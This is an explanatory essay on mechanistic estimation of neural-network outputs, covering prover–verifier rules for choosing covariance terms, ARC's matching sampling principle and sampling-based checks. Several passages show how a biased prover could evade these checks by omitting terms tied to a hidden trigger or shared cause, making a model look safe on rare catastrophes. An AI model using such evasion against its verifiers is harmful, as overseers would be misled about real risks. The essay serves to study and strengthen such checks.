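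The inequality applies to statements that are true or false, but the neuron example shows the difficulty. It takes 1,250 positive pairs to cancel 1,250 negative ones, and both lists need the same number of bits to name. In the variant with 1,650 pairs at +0.06 and 3,300 at −0.03, however, it takes 200 negative pairs to cancel 100 positive ones. Naming the 200 negative pairs takes about 1,200 bits, compared with 700 for the misleading list, and a fixed constant can't make up for a difference that grows with the length of the list.

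### Complete, largest and random lists

A verifier can also set a rule for which terms the prover must track. If the rule requires every term up to a given order, the prover cannot choose among those terms, and the verifier only has to check that none is missing. However, tracking all of them takes a lot of computation for wide networks.

Tracking only the largest terms takes less computation and works well if a few terms dominate. In the neuron, however, all 4,950 covariances have the same magnitude. If the estimate can include only 1,250 pairs, a prover who breaks the ties can still choose 1,250 negative ones. If the verifier instead breaks the ties at random, the chosen pairs typically change s² by only 0.024 and the estimated mean activation by 0.005.

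This rule can also give a wrong estimate without a prover. In the variant with fewer but larger positive covariances, the 1,650 largest terms are exactly the positive ones, so a verifier who tracks them gets 0.69 instead of 0.40, the same error the most biased prover could cause. Ranking by size is safe only if the many small terms left out add up to little. It worked well on most tasks in the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues.

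Ranking by size also lets an opposing prover refute the claim that a list contains the largest pairs by naming one missing pair that is larger than a listed one. The verifier then computes both. In a deep network, the rule must also state which earlier terms to use when measuring a later one, because the later term's computed size depends on them.

If the verifier picks the pairs at random, it can also draw conclusions about the pairs it didn't pick. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a sum of 2^256 terms in which a thousand randomly chosen terms all equal 7. These terms make up a negligible part of the sum, but they are good evidence that it is about 7 × 2^256. This inference depends on how the terms were chosen, whereas the verifier can add a term's own value to the sum regardless of how it was chosen.

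For the neuron, computing 1,250 random pairs and scaling up their total estimates s² to within about 0.10 and the mean activation to within about 0.02. In the network of 100 identical copies, the same method gives the correct variance of 1, while counting only the selected pairs gives 0.26. The method is unreliable if a few pairs account for most of the total, because a random sample of 1,250 misses any given pair three times out of four.

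### Estimates without a prover

Wu and colleagues' method for wide random networks applies the complete rule most extensively. It propagates every cumulant up to a chosen order K from the inputs to the outputs, so nobody has to supply a list of terms, and the main choice left is K.

Dividing the mean squared error by the variance of the network's output over random inputs allows a comparison with sampling. On this scale, sampling with N inputs has an error of exactly 1/N, so an error of 0.0001 is as good as 10,000 samples. The true averages came from 2^34 samples, about 17 billion. For networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the best versions beat sampling at computing budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude. Quasi-Monte Carlo, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random sampling, improved on sampling by a factor of 10 at most.

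They also prove that, for a fixed depth and polynomial activation functions, the advantage over sampling grows with the width n. To reach a mean squared error of ε², sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε², and their faster version takes time proportional to n/ε², if ε² is at most of order 1/n². These comparisons count arithmetic operations, but in their current code, operations that make up a small fraction of the count take most of the running time.

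With a budget equal to 5,695 samples, the method beat every tested alternative on rare events until those events were nearly 10,000 times rarer than 1 in 5,695.

All of these results are for networks with random weights. Without a prover, only whoever chose the weights can still influence the estimate. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) points out that for the worst possible weights, the largest cumulants may not be those of low order. Someone who knows that the verifier stops at order K could choose weights whose important effects are in cumulants above that order. Wu and colleagues think that estimates for trained or adversarially chosen networks will probably require access to the training or selection process.

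The Alignment Research Center's current plan for trained networks would again involve choosing which terms to track. In May 2026, its paper *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* suggested giving the estimator advice about which higher-order terms to track and updating that advice at each training step. The advice would have the same role as a prover's list of terms, so it matters who writes it.

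The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has meanwhile continued to work on random networks. *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* invited people to improve on ARC's methods, with at least $100,000 in prizes for the later rounds. According to the contest page of AIcrowd, which runs the challenge with ARC, trained networks are the ultimate goal, and the existing methods break down as depth grows. ARC raised the number of hidden layers from 8 to 32 for the first phase after the warm-up.

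### The matching sampling principle

*Competing with sampling* calls ARC's longer-term goal the matching sampling principle. It is the conjecture that, for any type of network, some estimator does at least as well as sampling when given a suitable explanation π. In the time it takes to run the network on N inputs, the estimator should achieve a squared error no larger than sampling's, which is the variance of the output divided by N. The explanation can't be much longer than the list of the network's parameters.

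The estimator must also be "mechanistic", which ARC doesn't define formally. Roughly, it must deduce its estimate from the network's structure instead of generalising from observed outputs. Suppose a simple argument gives an estimate of 0 for the average output, but the estimator then finds that the output is 1 on a hundred of the 2^n possible inputs. If it has no structural reason to expect 1 on other inputs, it should return 100/2^n, whereas sampling only those hundred inputs would give 1.

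Stated this simply, the principle has a loophole, because the explanation π could just contain the answer. ARC therefore gives the network a second input c, called the context. The explanation can't depend on c, and the estimator has to be accurate on average over random contexts. An explanation that contains only one number would fail on most contexts.

The principle is only that a good explanation exists, so it doesn't rule out misleading ones. ARC mentions that if there isn't enough time to compute every covariance, the explanation could specify which ones the estimator should track. A list of 1,250 negative pairs would be such an explanation for the neuron. Its error is 0.40, while sampling 1,000 inputs typically gives an error of about 0.02. This doesn't contradict the principle, because other explanations do much better.

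ARC considered requiring the estimator to verify the explanation but decided against it. Suppose a training process tries many sets of parameters and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by luck. An algorithm that tracked the process can report this but can't give a short proof, so the estimator has to accept the report without one. If the estimator had to verify explanations, ARC would allow it more time by a factor equal to the size of the parameters. ARC doesn't expect such a factor to be practical, since a network with four hidden layers of 256 neurons has about 328,000 weights.

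In ARC's "train and explain" version, the explanation comes from an algorithm that runs alongside training and takes about as much computation as the training itself. Accuracy is then guaranteed on average over the randomness in training and over random contexts. This guarantee protects a verifier who runs the explaining algorithm or trusts whoever does, but not one who accepts an explanation from a party with a stake in the estimate.

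The guarantee also doesn't cover questions chosen because of their errors. If the errors for 256 output neurons are independent and normally distributed, the largest overestimate is typically about 2.8 standard deviations. A prover who chooses which neuron to ask about can exploit this without changing any terms.

Some explanations would give a prover more power than a list of terms does. In 2025, ARC was working on networks with one very wide hidden layer and a trained second layer. In its partial solution, the explanation contains tables of coefficients that describe the function the network computes. Unlike a prover who only names covariances, one who supplies coefficients could give false values, and ARC's principle doesn't require the estimator to detect them.

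### Random inputs as a check

The verifier can check an ordinary average by running the neuron on random inputs. The neuron's activation has a standard deviation of 0.58, so its average over 1,000 random inputs will typically be within 0.02 of the true mean. If the prover claims a mean of 0.69, the sampled average of about 0.40 will be roughly 16 standard errors away, which refutes the claim whatever terms the prover listed.

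Smaller errors take more samples to detect. A 1,000-bit budget allows an estimate of 0.42, and detecting the error in it would take about 5,000 sampled inputs. But a verifier that has sampled that many inputs already has an accurate average and no longer needs the prover's estimate.

For rare events, sampling can refute an estimate that is too high much more easily than one that is too low. If the detector fired on 1 in 530 inputs, as the list of all positive pairs implies, it would fire at least once in 1,600 inputs 95% of the time, so seeing no firings in that many inputs would be strong evidence against the claim. To refute a claim of less than one in a trillion, the verifier has to see the detector fire. At the true rate of 1 in 3.5 million, the verifier needs about 10 million inputs for a 95% chance of seeing that. Sampling is therefore less likely to catch a prover who makes a model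 look safe by giving an estimate that is too low.

The verifier can do better by sampling the weighted sum that feeds the detector. The list of 625 negative pairs implies that this sum has a variance of 0.5, but 1,000 inputs are enough to measure its true variance of 1 to within about 5%. This shows that the list's estimate is wrong even if the detector never fires. Putting the measured variance into the Gaussian formula typically gives a failure probability between 1 in 2 million and 1 in 6.4 million, close to the true figure.

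This works only if the Gaussian formula holds far from the mean. Suppose that on one input in 100,000, a hidden trigger sets the weighted sum to 6. The detector then fires about 36 times as often as the formula predicts. But the trigger adds less than 0.0004 to the variance, and a random sample of 1,000 inputs has a 99% chance of not containing it. A prover who knows about the trigger can list every covariance correctly, leave out the higher-order terms that describe it, and pass the check.

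ARC gives an example of combining structure with sampling. A catastrophe detector outputs 1 only if three conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. If the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−18. Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, while estimating the combined probability directly would take about 10^18.

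The improvement comes entirely from assuming independence, which those samples barely test. If a shared cause makes all three conditions hold on one input in ten billion, the true probability is a hundred million times the estimate, but three million samples would almost certainly contain no such input. A prover who knows about the shared cause can keep the estimate low by leaving it out.

Sampling also can't show why a neuron has the mean activation it does, so many different lists of pairs can match the same sampled average. Any list with as many positive pairs as negative ones gives exactly the right mean for the neuron, and about one in 88 of the 2^4,950 possible lists is balanced this way.

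These lists can give different estimates when the inputs change. Suppose 500 of the negative pairs are no longer correlated on a new set of inputs and everything else stays the same. The true s² rises to 1.4 and the true mean activation to 0.47. The full list gives 0.47, but a balanced list that leaves out those 500 pairs still gives 0.40. Samples from the old inputs can't show which list will stay accurate.
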